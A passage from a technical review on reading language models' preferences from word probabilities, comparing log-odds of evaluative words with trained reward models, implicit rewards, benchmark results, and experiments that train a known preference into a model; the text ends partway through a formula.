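The probes agreed better with the experts in seven of the eight cases. Part of this advantage comes from training on expert ratings, which the digit scores did not use. When Haldar and colleagues also fitted the judges' scores to those ratings, agreement improved but remained below that of the probes.

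The failure on fluency may come from the instructions. The prompt asked for text without formatting problems, and all the summaries were in lower case, so the models may have marked them down for this while the experts ignored it. If so, the models had information about fluency as the experts understood it, but the digits they gave measured something slightly different.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the judge may not use it when it gives a verdict.

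### From digits and letters to "good"

Reading probabilities should also help with evaluative words, and may help even more. A pair such as "good" and "bad" is as coarse a scale as ACCEPT and REJECT, so written verdicts would leave many responses tied. Gondara and colleagues note that weighting the verdicts by their probabilities would make even a two-word scale effectively continuous, which the log-odds score already does.

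Findings about particular digits and letters apply less well to evaluative words. The preference for round numbers has no exact counterpart among words, although a similar problem arises because some words are more likely than others regardless of the response. Position bias arises only when two responses share a prompt, so it doesn't affect a score for "good" after a single response. A letter such as "A" expresses no approval on its own. Its probability reflects a comparison that the prompt explicitly requests, but "good" after a response may not refer to the response.

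The probability of "yes" is an intermediate case, because the question supplies the evaluative word. The judges in these comparisons were instruction-tuned, so their accuracy is little evidence about base models. A researcher could compare the two measures directly on the response pairs used by Girrbach and colleagues, following each response with "This response is" and computing the log-odds score of "good" against "bad". The test would be how often this score favors the same response as people do, and as the probability of "yes" does. Running it on a base model and its instruction-tuned version would show whether the ability to rank responses depends on instruction tuning or was already present in the predictions of ordinary text.

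## Comparison with trained reward models

Premise 5 requires word scores to agree with trained reward models, which learn directly from human choices. Researchers have mostly tested this on single words, by checking whether a language model assigns high probability to the answers that a reward model scores highly. The two often agree, but part of the agreement does not come from human choices, because developers build reward models from language models and some of the language model's bias toward certain words remains after training.

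### Scoring every token as an answer

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* tested ten reward models by scoring every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This method, called exhaustive token search, takes one pass per token, which is about 128,000 passes for a reward model built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for one built on Google's Gemma 2. A language model computes the likelihood of every token as the next one in a single pass.

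Here the question stays the same and the words change, unlike in the usual word measure. The prior probability of each word therefore no longer cancels, so a common word can rank higher just because it is common.

The smallest Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to words for love, joy, wonder and hope. A Llama-based model from the same developer ranked "freedom" first and also scored "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to words for violence, profanities and slurs, while the Llama-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code. A low reward can therefore mean that a word names something terrible or that it is not an answer. Both models also gave very low scores to some names of minority groups. The researchers suspect that the models learned to penalise these names because they appear disproportionately in rejected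 responses.

### Framing, word frequency and human rankings

Changing "greatest" to "worst" did not exactly reverse the ranking, because code fragments scored low on both questions and evasive answers such as "depends" and "impossible" scored high on both. The score from a single question therefore reflects both approval of a word and how well the word generally fits as an answer, much as the log-odds of "yes" reflect both approval and a general tendency to answer "yes".

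The question also affected how finely the models distinguished between words. When the models were asked for the best thing, scores in nine of the ten rose more steeply with emotional tone among positive words than among negative ones. When they were asked for the worst thing, five showed the opposite pattern. Developers usually ask annotators which response is better, not which is worse, and the researchers suggest this may leave reward models less able to tell bad responses apart.

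Common words also scored higher. The link between word frequency and reward was statistically significant in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". Positive words are more common in English, so the researchers repeated the analysis with emotional tone held constant. The link was then significant in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". Tone may therefore explain much of the effect for the two positive questions but not for "worst". The Bradley–Terry loss does not itself favour common words, so the researchers suspect that the effect carries over from the underlying language model. If so, rewards and uncorrected log-probabilities could agree partly because both tend to be higher for common words.

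The researchers took human rankings from EloEverything, a website where volunteers see two items from Wikipedia (things, people or concepts) and choose which they rank higher. The data covered 1.8 million choices among more than 7,000 items. The reward models scored the same items as answers to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?" The researchers compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, the proportion of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the proportion they put in opposite orders. τ between the human ranking and those of the reward models averaged 0.29 and ranged from 0.22 to 0.39. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.29 means that two rankings agree on the order of about 65% of pairs. τ between pairs of reward models averaged 0.55, or agreement on about 78% of pairs, so the reward models' rankings were more similar to one another than to the human ranking.

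The website's users ranked "Universe" first, but it came 320th on average in the models' rankings. "Computer" fell from about 95th to 1,352nd, and "Black people" from about 203rd to 6,591st. "Unconditional love" came first in five of the ten models, and "Sports bra" came first in one. The users were volunteers, not a representative sample, and they saw pictures that the models were not given, so some mismatch is expected. These differences don't explain why the rankings also vary between reward models with the same purpose.

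### The same question for language models

The researchers also examined the log-probabilities of fine-tuned language models, and report that common tokens such as "The" and "A" ranked too high for the lists to be as informative as the rewards. "The" is a reasonable first token for an answer like "The greatest thing is love", so its high rank reflects the form of the answer and is weak evidence about value.

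Their lists for the Gemma models are more encouraging than this summary suggests. "Love" was the most likely first token in four of the five instruction-tuned models, and "The" was the most likely in the smallest first-generation model. Among the five base models, "The" came first in four and "Love" in the largest. The base models' top answers also included "God", "Pizza" and "Chocolate", which did not rank near the top in the instruction-tuned or reward models.

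Scoring each token by its log-probability after the "best" question minus its log-probability after the "worst" question brought the lists closer to the reward models' rankings. In the newer and larger models, the lists began to resemble a scale from "Love" to "Despair". The subtraction corrects for how likely each token is regardless of the question. Suppose "The" has a probability of 0.30 after both questions, while "love" has 0.05 after "best" and 0.0005 after "worst". "The" then scores 0 and "love" scores 4.6, even though "The" was six times as likely as "love" after the "best" question.

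### Agency and communion

In their follow-up, Christian and colleagues tested whether the difference between Gemma and Llama holds beyond "love" and "freedom", which were single examples from a few models. They used ten reward models, four built on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3, and 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. The words came from lists psychologists had compiled for two broad kinds of value, agency, which covers individual goals and includes words such as "success" and "capability", and communion, which covers relationships and includes "love" and "friends".

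On questions about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed on questions about the worst thing, which suggests that they reflect value and not just a general tendency to score certain words highly. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. Communion words still outnumbered agency words among the ten highest-scoring tokens in both families, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33 in the Llama-based models and 5 and 0 in the Gemma-based models.

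A second set of word lists, for five moral concerns, gave a less clear result. On positive questions, which asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. On negative questions, which asked for the worst thing, only the difference for care reversed, and the differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction. These three differences may therefore reflect how highly a model scores the words as answers in general, more than a preference for what the words name.

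Christian and colleagues then looked for the difference in the language models themselves, comparing Gemma 2 2B with Llama 3.2 3B on 82 agency and communion nouns that are single tokens in both vocabularies. The log-probabilities of the instruction-tuned versions showed the same pattern as the rewards. Llama ranked agency nouns higher and Gemma ranked communion nouns higher on positive questions, and the reverse held on negative ones. The log-probabilities of the base models, which had no preference training, also showed this pattern. The statistical test treats the 54 closely paraphrased wordings as separate observations, so it is stronger evidence that the pattern survives rewording than that it would appear with quite different questions.

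### From preference training to an implicit reward

The same comparison can be made with a score that has the form of a reward. When developers fine-tune a language model with a reward model, they usually also penalise it for moving far from where it started. For a prompt x, they look for the probabilities P that maximise

$$\sum_y P(y \mid x)\,r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(P \,\|\, P_{\text{before}}\big)$$

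The first term is the average reward. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure the distance from the original model, and β sets how much that distance costs. To find the best P, define

$$P^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,P_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r and substituting it into the objective gives

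$$\beta \log Z(x) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(P \,\|\, P^*\big)$$

The first term does not depend on P. The divergence is never negative and is zero only if P equals P*, so P* is the best solution. If training reaches it, P* is the model after training, and the reward must have been

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{P_{\text{after}}(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so the log-ratio alone is enough to rank the answers. The formula for the implicit reward follows from this.

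The formula also works for two models when neither was trained from the other, provided they share a set of tokens and give every token a nonzero probability. With Gemma as "before" and Llama as "after", it gives the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. This reward describes how the models differ and is not evidence of how Meta trained Llama.

In practice, the raw log-ratio fails on rare tokens. If a meaningless fragment has a probability of 10⁻¹² in Gemma and 10⁻⁹ in Llama, its log-ratio is 6.9. A word that rises from 0.1 to 0.6 has a log-ratio of only 1.8. The fragment would rank far above the word, although neither model would ever write it. Christian and colleagues therefore weight the log-ratio by the token's average probability in the two models. With p for the probability in the first model and q for the probability in the second, the mixture-weighted log-ratio is

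$$\text{MWLR} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

The word now scores 0.63 and the fragment about 0.000000003. Swapping the models changes only the sign of each score, which reverses the ranking. The researchers chose this formula from eight candidates, partly because it recovered words they had trained a model to favour. However, the weighted score no longer equals the reward in the derivation, because a large change in an unlikely word's probability now produces only a small score.

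In a ranking of the 85,517 tokens that Gemma and Llama share, "Freedom" had the highest score for the "greatest thing" question (0.50), so it was the token that most distinguished Llama 3.2 3B from Gemma 2 2B. The asterisks that mark bold text (−0.51) and "Love" (−0.39) were at the other end. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models. The gap grew with the size of the Gemma model and, with one exception, with the size of the Llama model.

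The asterisks show that a formatting habit can produce as large a score as a difference in values. Differences in how the models split words into tokens can also distort the list. Llama's highest-scoring tokens included "Friend" and "Har", which could begin "Friendship" and "Harmony", both communion words. If Gemma encodes such a word as one token and Llama as two, the first piece will look like a preference specific to Llama.

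### How much preference training removes

To see whether preference training removes the difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with the same data and settings. They saved each model every 1,000 steps and repeated the token search on each saved version. With about 77,000 human preferences, the gap between the two models narrowed over the first four saved versions and then stopped narrowing. The rankings of agency and communion words had settled by about a third of the way through training, and a gap remained.

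The models moved towards each other. The Gemma-based model raised its score for "choice" and lowered those for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based model raised "families" and "marriages" and lowered "decision". The researchers also trained models on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 preferences from a different dataset. The source of the data made little difference, but the gap between Llama and Gemma faded only with roughly 100,000 preferences or more.

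That figure does not carry over to other models. A reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one. The gap between it and the Llama-based model did not narrow during training and, if anything, grew. After about 100,000 preferences, the Qwen-based model still differed from the other two. Another team trained Llama- and Gemma-based reward models on more than 630,000 preferences, and the gap between them was also large. That team used a method designed to preserve the language model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its word preferences too.

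These experiments used small models and measured only two kinds of value, but the difference that remained after training matches one already present in the language models' word probabilities.

### Why agreement can be weak evidence

If Gemma's log-probabilities and the scores of a Gemma-based reward model rank words in a similar order, this could be because both track what people value, or equally because the reward model inherited Gemma's leanings.

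A high correlation between the two scores can be misleading, because they can agree closely even when neither tracks human preferences well. In a hypothetical example, human preferences account for 20% of the variance in each score, leanings that both models share account for 50%, and unrelated noise accounts for the remaining 30%. If these parts are independent, the two scores correlate at 0.70, but each correlates with human preferences at only √0.20, or about 0.45. If the reward model came from a different family with unrelated leanings, the correlation between the two scores would fall to 0.20.

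It is therefore more informative to compare across families, setting Gemma's log-probabilities against a Llama-based reward model's scores and Llama's against a Gemma-based model's. Even this doesn't remove every shared influence, because developers train both families on similar web text and both seem to favour common words. The strongest check uses items on which the language model and people are known to disagree. If the reward model's scores match people's judgments on those items, its training has added something that the language model's log-probabilities lack.

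*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an assistant can perform much worse if the reward model used to train it comes from a different model family. This gives developers a practical reason to keep the two in the same family. In many cases, a researcher who compares an assistant's word probabilities with the reward model behind it will therefore be comparing closely related models.

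### Explicit and implicit reward models

How a reward is computed also affects what it measures. An explicit reward model computes the reward ⟨u, h⟩, the dot product of a trained vector u and the hidden representation h of the prompt and response. An implicit reward model uses the log-ratio of the response's probabilities. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds from the same language models, with the same data and loss, to find out why implicit ones often judge new responses less accurately.

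Their explanation starts with what one training comparison does to the reward of a new response. For an explicit model whose hidden representations stay fixed, the change is proportional to

$$\langle h_{\text{new}},\; h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}} \rangle$$

The reward rises if the model represents the new response more like the chosen response than like the rejected one. Representations tend to reflect meaning, so what the model learns from this pair can also apply to a response in entirely different words.

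An implicit reward model depends on the particular tokens it was trained on. When answers are one token long and the model's representations are fixed, training it to prefer "good" over "bad" involves only the difference between their logits, so only the two rows of the matrix U that produce those logits change. The rows for "excellent" and "awful" don't change, so the model learns nothing about which is better. Razin and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, an implicit reward model's accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens stays at exactly 50%. An explicit model can do better if its representations are well organised. In real training the representations also change, so the proof describes a tendency rather than a strict limit.

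With longer responses the effect can reverse. Training raises the probability of the chosen response's tokens and lowers the probability of others that would fit in the same place, including the words of a paraphrase. In a controlled test, the researchers trained four small models to prefer responses that agree with a statement over responses that disagree. Both kinds of reward model were 100% accurate on the original responses. On paraphrases, the explicit reward models were still 100% accurate, but the implicit ones were only about 2% accurate, which means they almost always scored the wrong response higher.

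The difference was smaller with realistic data. The table shows average accuracy in percent for six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar responses | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | Similar responses | 97.1 | 97.2 |
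| | Same subject, different wording | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

Implicit models did worse when the wording was new, but better when the subject changed from chat to mathematics and code.

Razin and colleagues also ruled out a popular alternative explanation, that implicit models do worse because they must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. They trained both kinds of model to recognise routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit models recognised 99.3% of the test cases correctly but produced no correct routes.

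The word measure belongs with the explicit kind in one respect. Since the logits are z = Uh, the log-odds score can be written as

$$L = z_+ - z_- = \langle U_+ - U_-,\; h \rangle$$

where U₊ and U₋ are the rows of U for the positive and the negative word. This has the same form as an explicit reward, with the difference between two word rows in place of u. The item affects the score only through its representation, so a paraphrase should receive a similar score. Razin and colleagues' main conclusions about explicit models also hold for models trained to answer "Yes" to good responses. But nobody has fitted the direction U₊ − U₋ to human choices. The form of the score offers some protection against changes in wording and no assurance that it measures preference.

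### Can any model's logits serve as a reward?

In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) make the much stronger claim that every model trained to predict the next token already contains a general reward model, which developers can read from the logits without further training. Their argument comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which uses an expert's behaviour to infer the reward the expert seems to be pursuing. One version looks for a value Q(s,a) for each possible next token a after a text s, such that a softmax over these values makes the expert's actual choices as likely as possible. Next-token training has the same objective, so the logits are a solution.

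The reward of a single token then follows from the logits:

$$r(s_h,a_h) = \alpha \log P(a_h \mid s_h) + V(s_h) - V(s_{h+1}), \qquad V(s) = \alpha \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$$

Here s_h is the text before token a_h, and α is a temperature. When the rewards of all tokens in a response are added up, each V cancels against the next one and only the first remains:

$$r(x,y) = \alpha \log P(y \mid x) + V(x)$$

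V(x) is the same for two responses to the same prompt, so the proposed reward ranks them by how probable they are. Li and colleagues acknowledge that responses that are frequent in the training data will tend to have higher rewards.

Whether the implied reward represents a human preference depends on who wrote the training text. A reward can be derived for any author, because any set of choice probabilities is optimal for some reward. For text from the open web, the reward describes what web authors tend to write, including insults and advertisements.

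Li and colleagues also prove that their reward predicts preferences nearly as well as the true one if the model is close to the expert. The error in a preference probability is at most αHε/2, where H is the number of tokens and ε is the largest error in any token's log-probability. For a response of 500 tokens and α = 1, the bound is below 1 only if ε is below 0.004. The bound is uninformative for a model with larger errors, because an error in a probability cannot exceed 1 anyway.

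They present the probability of "Yes" after "Is the answer correct?" as a special case of their reward. This gives the word measure a theoretical basis for comparing "Yes" with "No" after the same response. Comparing "Yes" after two different responses requires a further assumption, because the response is now part of the prompt, so V differs between the responses and no longer cancels. Buchanan and Foster had to make a similar assumption about logits in separate prompts.

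The experimental results are better than these objections might suggest. The table shows percent accuracy on RM-Bench, a collection of response pairs. The two methods without reward training use Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Method | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety | Hard pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response probability | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 49.4 | 70.2 |
| Probability of "Yes" | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 57.8 | 64.6 |
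| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (trained) | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward (trained) | 71.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 87.5 | 56.1 | 69.5 |

The response probability matched the best trained model on average because it was much better on chat, though slightly worse on the other three subjects. The probability of "Yes" was less accurate overall but did best on the hard pairs, where the response probability was no better than guessing. Because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is instruction-tuned, the experiment doesn't show that a base model contains an equally good reward.

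The reward also changes with the instructions. When Li and colleagues added a prompt suited to academic readers, the method agreed with academic preferences 76.9% of the time. With a prompt suited to entertainment, agreement with the same preferences fell to 30.4%. This flexibility is useful to developers, but it makes the reward harder to describe as the model's single learned preference. Li and colleagues also warn that training a model on its own reward could reinforce its existing biases.

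### Benchmark results

Benchmarks compare prompted judges with trained reward models more broadly. On the original *RewardBench* (2024), the best trained models beat the best judges. Models scored about 20 points lower on its successor, for which Malik and colleagues collected 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, a model must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing is right 25% of the time. The table shows some of the top results. The judges in it date from 2025, and developers have released stronger models since.

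| Model | Type | Average | Facts | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Trained reward model | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompted judge | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Prompted judge | 77.7 | 67.4 | 57.5 | 85.2 | 90.9 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | Trained reward model | 76.7 | 78.5 | 37.2 | 70.0 | 95.8 |
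| Claude Opus 4 | Prompted judge | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Prompted judge | 75.4 | 73.3 | 54.4 | 75.0 | 90.3 |

A trained reward model with 8 billion parameters had the highest average, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 12 points higher than it on mathematics. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) similarly reports that, for long responses, most of the top models are trained reward models but judges do better on reasoning. The judges in the table either picked the best response or rated each one. Anthropic's interface returns no log-probabilities, so at least the Claude results must come from written verdicts. Reading the probabilities of the ratings might have improved these results by breaking ties.

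A high score on such a benchmark does not mean a model shares people's values. Malik and colleagues chose tasks with right and wrong answers to avoid the subjectivity of human preferences. Four of the ten reward models in the agency and communion study appear among their top results. The three built on Gemma scored between 75.3 and 76.7, and the one built on Llama scored 73.9. These scores are close, although the two families rank words like "freedom" and "love" differently.

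## Tests on models trained to have a known preference

When a word score disagrees with a survey or a reward model, it is hard to tell which one is wrong, because nobody knows in advance what a model's natural preferences are. To test premise 6, researchers train a known preference into a model and check whether a measure detects it. How much a success proves depends on how they trained the preference. In two of the three main experiments, they trained the same probabilities that they later measured.

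### Ten words for authority

Christian and colleagues used such a test to choose the mixture-weighted log-ratio, their score for how two models differ. They took ten words from a psychological word list for authority: respect, authority, tradition, honor, obedience, permission, hierarchy, leadership, duty and compliance. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on 360 examples, each pairing a question about the best or greatest thing with one of the ten words as the answer. They then tried nine wordings that were not in the training data, and the model answered every one with a word from the list.

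For each token, the researchers calculated eight candidate scores from its probabilities before and after training. They then counted how many of the ten words were among the ten highest-scoring tokens. Four of the scores ranked all ten words in the top ten when the questions used the training chat template. Without that template, the mixture-weighted log-ratio tied with a version weighted only by the probability after training.

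The probability used to weight the log-ratio can change which word ranks first. In an invented example, training raises the probability of "obedience" from 0.00001 to 0.1 and that of "love" from 0.05 to 0.06. Weighting by the probability before training gives "obedience" a score of 0.00009 and "love" 0.009, so the trained-in word ranks far below a word whose probability hardly changed. Weighting by the average of the probabilities before and after training (the mixture) gives scores of 0.46 and 0.01, which puts "obedience" first.

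The chosen score was also specific, since only the authority list, of the ten word lists the researchers checked, had a nonzero score. But they picked the score because it did well on this test, so the result probably overstates how well it would do on another trained-in preference. The method also requires the model's probabilities from before training, which a researcher studying a finished assistant may not have.

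### Two levels of risk aversion

Buchanan and Foster installed a number instead of a set of words. In their formula, the value of a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ is

$$V = \mu - \beta(\mu^2 + \sigma^2)$$

The smaller Llama 3.1 model originally had a β of 0.0091. One copy was trained towards a β of 0.0045 and another towards 0.0001, which is close to indifference to risk.

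For example, portfolio A might have a return of 8% and a standard deviation of 15%, and portfolio B a return of 14% and a standard deviation of 35%. At the original β, A is worth 5.4 and B 1.1, so the model should choose A. It should choose B at a β of 0.0045, where A is worth 6.7 and B 7.6, and at a β of 0.0001, where A is worth 8.0 and B 13.9.

The main part of the training loss penalises the distance between the model's actual logit gap and the gap that the target implies:

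$$\Delta z^* = \kappa\,(V_A - V_B)$$

On portfolio pairs outside the training data, the estimates of β were 0.004560 (standard error 0.000017) and 0.000087 (standard error 0.000003). Buchanan and Foster write that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but the estimates are about 3.5 and 4.3 standard errors from the targets, which would put both targets outside the intervals. The errors are still small in practice, at 1.3% and 13% of the target values.

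Hitting the target β did not guarantee a consistent preference. An earlier version of the training also produced estimates that round to 0.0045 and 0.0001. But the copy with the lower β scored only 0.606 on reflexivity (the equal treatment of identical options) and 0.355 on independence of irrelevant alternatives, compared with 0.836 and 0.920 for the original model. Adding penalties for position bias and for changes caused by a third option raised the copy's scores to 0.994 and 0.948.

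### Why the recovery is nearly circular

In the authority experiment, the training loss for each example is −log P(word | question), and the candidate scores use the same log-probability. In the portfolio experiment, minimizing the loss adjusts the gap between the logits of A and B, and the estimate of β comes from that gap. So if training works in either experiment, the measured quantity has to move in the intended direction.

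The experiments can still rule out formulas, because one that failed here would be useless elsewhere. Christian and colleagues showed that some formulas miss a large change when it is mixed in with thousands of irrelevant tokens. Buchanan and Foster showed that their estimator is roughly accurate on new portfolios. But neither experiment shows that "good" becomes more likely after an item when a model has learned to prefer that item in some other way.

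### Tags in pretraining text

An older line of research trains models to associate a token with a preference. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained small models of 124 million parameters from scratch. In the version that worked best, an automatic scorer assigned one of two special tokens, "good" or "bad", which was placed before each sentence or line of the training text. For offensive language, the scorer was a classifier trained to recognise toxic comments, and a sentence received the "good" token if its score passed a threshold.

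The researchers generated text by starting the model with the good tag. The average toxicity of its output was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained on the same kind of text without tags. The tagged model was also trained on the offensive sentences, but it had learned to predict them after the bad tag.

Because each tag comes before its sentence, the probability of the good tag predicts whether the next sentence will be good and doesn't rate the previous one. To rate a sentence, a researcher could compare how likely it is after each tag, as in the reversed score that Kumar and colleagues used for text classification.

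*Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a tag whose probability is a more direct measure of whether text is unsafe. The developers insert this warning token at random positions in unsafe text, amounting to 5% of its length, and never insert it in safe text. If the model learns these frequencies perfectly, the probability of the tag at any point is 0.05 times the probability that the text is unsafe. A tag probability of 0.03 would therefore mean a 60% chance that the text is unsafe. The follow-up *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) describes a search procedure that uses the tag's probability while the model writes. The procedure keeps several possible continuations and drops those that the tag is likely to follow.

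Tagged pretraining shows that the likelihood of an evaluative token can reflect a preference when developers link the two. Even then, the tag follows the scorer's judgments, including its mistakes, and these judgments may differ from what people prefer. The ordinary word "good" has no such deliberate link, because no scorer decides where web authors write it.

### An internal direction for value

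*The Value Axis* avoids most of the circularity because the researchers trained the model's choices and measured something else. They looked for a direction in the internal activity of Qwen3-8B that reflects whether the model is on the right track. They used 300 synthetic conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. They measured activity in the first paragraph the player rewrote after discovering the rule. The direction is the average activity after the point where that paragraph satisfies the rule, minus the average activity before that point.

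They then trained 50 copies of the model, each to pick one word, such as "accordion", from a list of four or five items. They used direct preference optimisation, which puts the implicit reward of the chosen and rejected responses into the Bradley–Terry loss. This directly raises the probability of "accordion" relative to the other items, but the loss does not include the value direction. The table shows the results on new lists.

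| Measurement | Models | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model picks the preferred word | 50 | 27% | 88% |
| Direction is highest on the preferred word, in the assistant's reply | 50 | 21% | 36.2% |
| Direction is highest on the preferred word, in the user's message | 10 | 19.3% | 20.2% |
| Direction is lowest on a word the model learned to avoid | 10 | 21.9% | 27.3% |

The rate in the second row rose for 44 of the 50 models. The effect also appeared in ordinary sentences, with 20 sentences for each word. The preferred word's value rose about 25 times as much as the values of the other 49 words, for which that model had received no preference training. These results are good evidence that the direction responds to training, but it is a weak detector. The models chose the preferred word 88% of the time, but the direction identified it in only about a third of trials.

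The direction did not change on the preferred word in the user's message. If it measured how much the model likes accordions, it should rise wherever the word appears, so the researchers think it reflects the assistant's confidence in its own course. They found a second direction by comparing the paragraph before the first positive feedback with the one after it. This direction rose on the preferred word in both the user's message and the assistant's. Adding it to the model's internal activity on an item in the user's list raised the rate at which the original model chose that item from 37.7% to 44.1%, while adding the first direction did not help. A study of evaluative words could face the same ambiguity, since "good" may express confidence after an assistant's own answer but approval after a user's description.

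The researchers also checked whether the value direction makes "yes" more likely regardless of the question. They gave the original model partial solutions to competition mathematics problems and asked whether the answer would be correct. Pushing the model's internal activity towards high value produced more "yes" answers. The same push produced fewer when they asked whether the answer would be incorrect, whereas a general bias towards "yes" would have produced more in both cases. This check concerns confidence in mathematics, and the researchers did not repeat it for the trained-in words.

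### False alarms

Tests on models trained to have a known preference mainly measure sensitivity, which is how often a score detects a preference that is present. They provide less information about false positives, where the score indicates a preference the model doesn't have. In a hypothetical case, a score rises in 90% of models with a certain preference and in 40% of models without it. If one model in ten has the preference, 9% of all models have it and show a rise, while 36% show a rise without having it. Four out of five rises are then false positives, despite the high sensitivity.

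Several controls can expose false alarms, including the 49 other words in the value experiment and the models trained to avoid a word. The training data for the avoidance models contain the same kind of lists with the chosen and rejected answers swapped, so a measure that depended only on how often a word had appeared in training would rise for both preferred and avoided words.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* uses a different control, in which a prompt such as "you adore cheese" installs the preference. The paper compares the resulting changes in the model's choices with the changes predicted by a probe trained on the model's internal activity. The correlation was about 0.95 for tasks on the prompted subject. But a prompt containing the word "adore" could affect a measure through its wording alone, and this risk would be especially high for the probabilities of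 words like "good".

In a related experiment, the researchers trained a second probe, as a control, on a separate model that only encodes the content of text. Under the default persona, both probes rated harmful tasks below benign ones. Under a prompt for an evil persona, the probe on Gemma 3 27B reversed, from −4.52 to +1.15, while the text-only probe moved from −3.23 to −1.01 and kept its sign. The wording of the conversation is therefore unlikely to explain the whole reversal. But a prompt telling the model to lie also reversed the text-only probe's ratings of true and false statements, so each new test needs this control.

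### Installing a preference without the answer words

A stronger test of evaluative words would be to train a model to have a preference through choices alone, with no "good", "bad" or synonyms in the training data, and then measure whether the probabilities of those words change. No published study appears to have done exactly this, but two have done most of the steps.

In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to always choose the riskier option in 500 multiple-choice questions written without terms such as "risk" and "chance". They trained a cautious model on the same questions with the answers flipped. They then asked each model to describe its attitude to risk in one word. The risk-seeking model answered "Bold" 54% of the time, "Aggressive" 23% and "Reckless" 20%. The cautious model always answered "Cautious". These frequencies estimate word probabilities,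 so training on choices can change the probabilities of descriptive words that don't appear in the training data.

The answers also show why approval is harder to test than description. A model that takes risks could be called "bold," which is usually praise, or "reckless," which is criticism. The same training could make the model more likely to choose a gamble without raising the likelihood of "good" after a description of one. When the researchers asked how risk-seeking a friend named Lucy was, the risk-seeking model tended to describe her as a risk-taker too, though less strongly. Adding examples in which other people made ordinary choices almost eliminated this false positive, even for people who did not appear in the examples.

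Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to have preferences that nobody could guess in advance. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo, and gave each a random weight between −100 and 100 for each of five attributes, such as ceiling height, so a preference for low ceilings was as likely as one for high ceilings. The models learned from 50 choices per decision-maker and never saw the weights. The weights estimated from their new choices correlated with the target weights at 0.84 and 0.87, respectively.

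When the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute, the answers correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. Without the training, the same models' correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about condos explains very little of the result. But the models answered in written numbers, and the questions asked about weights rather than whether a low ceiling is good.

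A third approach is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own actions. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* trained models in a maze designed to have no emotional associations. The models' internal direction for punished moves promoted tokens for failure and impossibility. Preferences learned from neutral material can therefore involve parts of a model that also affect evaluative vocabulary. But this finding is about the words the direction promotes, not the probability of "bad" after a description of the punished move.

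A complete test could combine random preferences with flipped answers. One copy of a model would learn to choose flats with low ceilings, and a twin would learn the opposite from the same questions. With L₁ and L₂ for the log-odds scores of "good" against "bad" in the two copies, the effect on an item a is

$$E(a) = \big[L_1(a) - L_2(a)\big] - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c}\big[L_1(c) - L_2(c)\big]$$

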